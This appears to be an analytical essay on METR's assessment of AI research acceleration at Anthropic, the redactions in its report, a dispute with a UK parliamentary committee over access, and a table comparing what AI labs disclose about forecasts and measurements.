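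*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access it got from Anthropic as unprecedented. That access included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

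Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade, so the estimate may not hold for open-ended work. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before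 late 2025 had also been rather slow, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest interpretation, Anthropic would have been progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR stressed that its estimate was subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves about the answer.

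In informal Slack polls, staff reported a much more dramatic effect on their own work, saying on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the training run, and many of the extra experiments will fail.

The scores of unreleased models were especially informative. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its earlier rate. That explanation no longer fits well when the internal models are included. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models because it knew when each had become available to most of Anthropic's employees.

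### What the redactions left out

Under the terms of the assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had informed those conclusions, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

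According to Brinsa, METR said that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." An outside statistician can reanalyse the published benchmark scores and dispute the figure of 1.9, but METR also based its overall conclusion on private evidence. If the statistician got 1.3, METR could reply that the private evidence supported a higher number, and no outsider could check that claim.

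The redactions also removed much of what a forecaster would need. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If Anthropic continued at twice the old rate for two more years, it would make four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rate doubled again in the second year, it would make six. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The redacted analysis would help forecasters judge how seriously to take that extrapolation.

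Mowshowitz reports that the published conclusions still led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had previously expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The readers' reaction surprised Mowshowitz because both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same thing. Readers may have given METR's estimate more weight because METR, unlike the companies, had no shares to sell to investors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies themselves.

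Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. On November 6, the day after publication, she wrote, based on the public part, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its acceleration threshold. Anthropic told investors the same thing four days later.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. This concern about disclosing the details of a measurement also applies to disclosing a forecast's evidence and method.

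The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. She called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

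Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity can justify not publishing something, but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated reason is a better argument against publication than against Byrne's second request, because other developers would learn nothing from a copy that stayed secret. The company has already shown the evidence to METR in confidence. Anthropic could reply that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Parliamentary committees can also publish evidence they receive, so Anthropic would have to trust this one not to do so.

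Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, though he would have preferred fewer. He suggested that the US Congress should get the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

Anthropic redacted nothing from another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. The review, from October 2026, assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes. Comparing the two reviews suggests that Anthropic is more protective of information about the speed of its research than of criticism of its safety work. The comparison does not establish this, because the October reviewers worked from the internal risk report alone and so had far fewer secrets to reveal.

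### Who saw what

The table begins with forecasts and then turns to measurements.

| Item | Lab | Level of sharing | Audience | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic | Conclusion, with a range of dates | White House and public | March 2025 |
| Goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI | Conclusion, with a date | Public | Autumn 2025, repeated September 2026 |
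| Forecasts of a future model's metrics | Anthropic | Number | METR, in confidence | August to October 2026 |
| Acceleration threshold met, based on expected future models | Anthropic | Conclusion | Investors and public | November 2026 |
| Research acceleration "not yet by a factor of 2" | Anthropic | Conclusion | Public | August 2026 |
| Private estimate of just below 2 | Anthropic | Number and some evidence | METR, which later described it publicly | August to November 2026 |
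| Agents' use, working time and success rates | OpenAI | Numbers and some of the method of measurement | Public | September and November 2026 |
| AI-led research, oversight and compute | Anthropic | Numbers and the method of measurement | Public | September 2026 |
| Full evidence on research acceleration | Anthropic | Evidence | METR; most of the most informative part withheld from the public | August to November 2026 |
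| Pretraining loss curves | OpenAI and Anthropic | Numbers | Public | November and December 2026 |

The labs share measurements more readily than forecasts. They have given the public detailed numbers about the present, but none of the public forecasts in the table includes a probability. They shared detailed forecasts only with METR. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called Anthropic the only AI company known to have an official timeline for AGI, but that timeline didn't include a probability either.

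Labs may have reasons other than secrecy for publishing measurements rather than forecasts. A forecast can turn out wrong in a way a measurement can't, and a company about to sell shares has to be careful about its predictions. Some labs may also have no precise forecast to publish, because they can plan a training run without putting a probability on every ability the model might gain.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to decide what to withhold mainly by asking whether a rival could use the information to go faster. Whether the information is about the present or the future does not fully explain what labs withhold. Most of METR's assessment was about the present, and Anthropic still redacted the evidence that would have explained its speed. OpenAI published how many hours its agents worked, but not the training methods behind its improving models. If helping rivals is the main concern, a bare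 probability for the hacking case should be easier to publish than much of what METR saw, yet labs rarely publish one.

The table probably makes labs look more open than they are, because it can include only what somebody has revealed. Outsiders know that Anthropic has forecasts for a future model because METR was allowed to mention them, but they cannot count the forecasts that no evaluator has seen.
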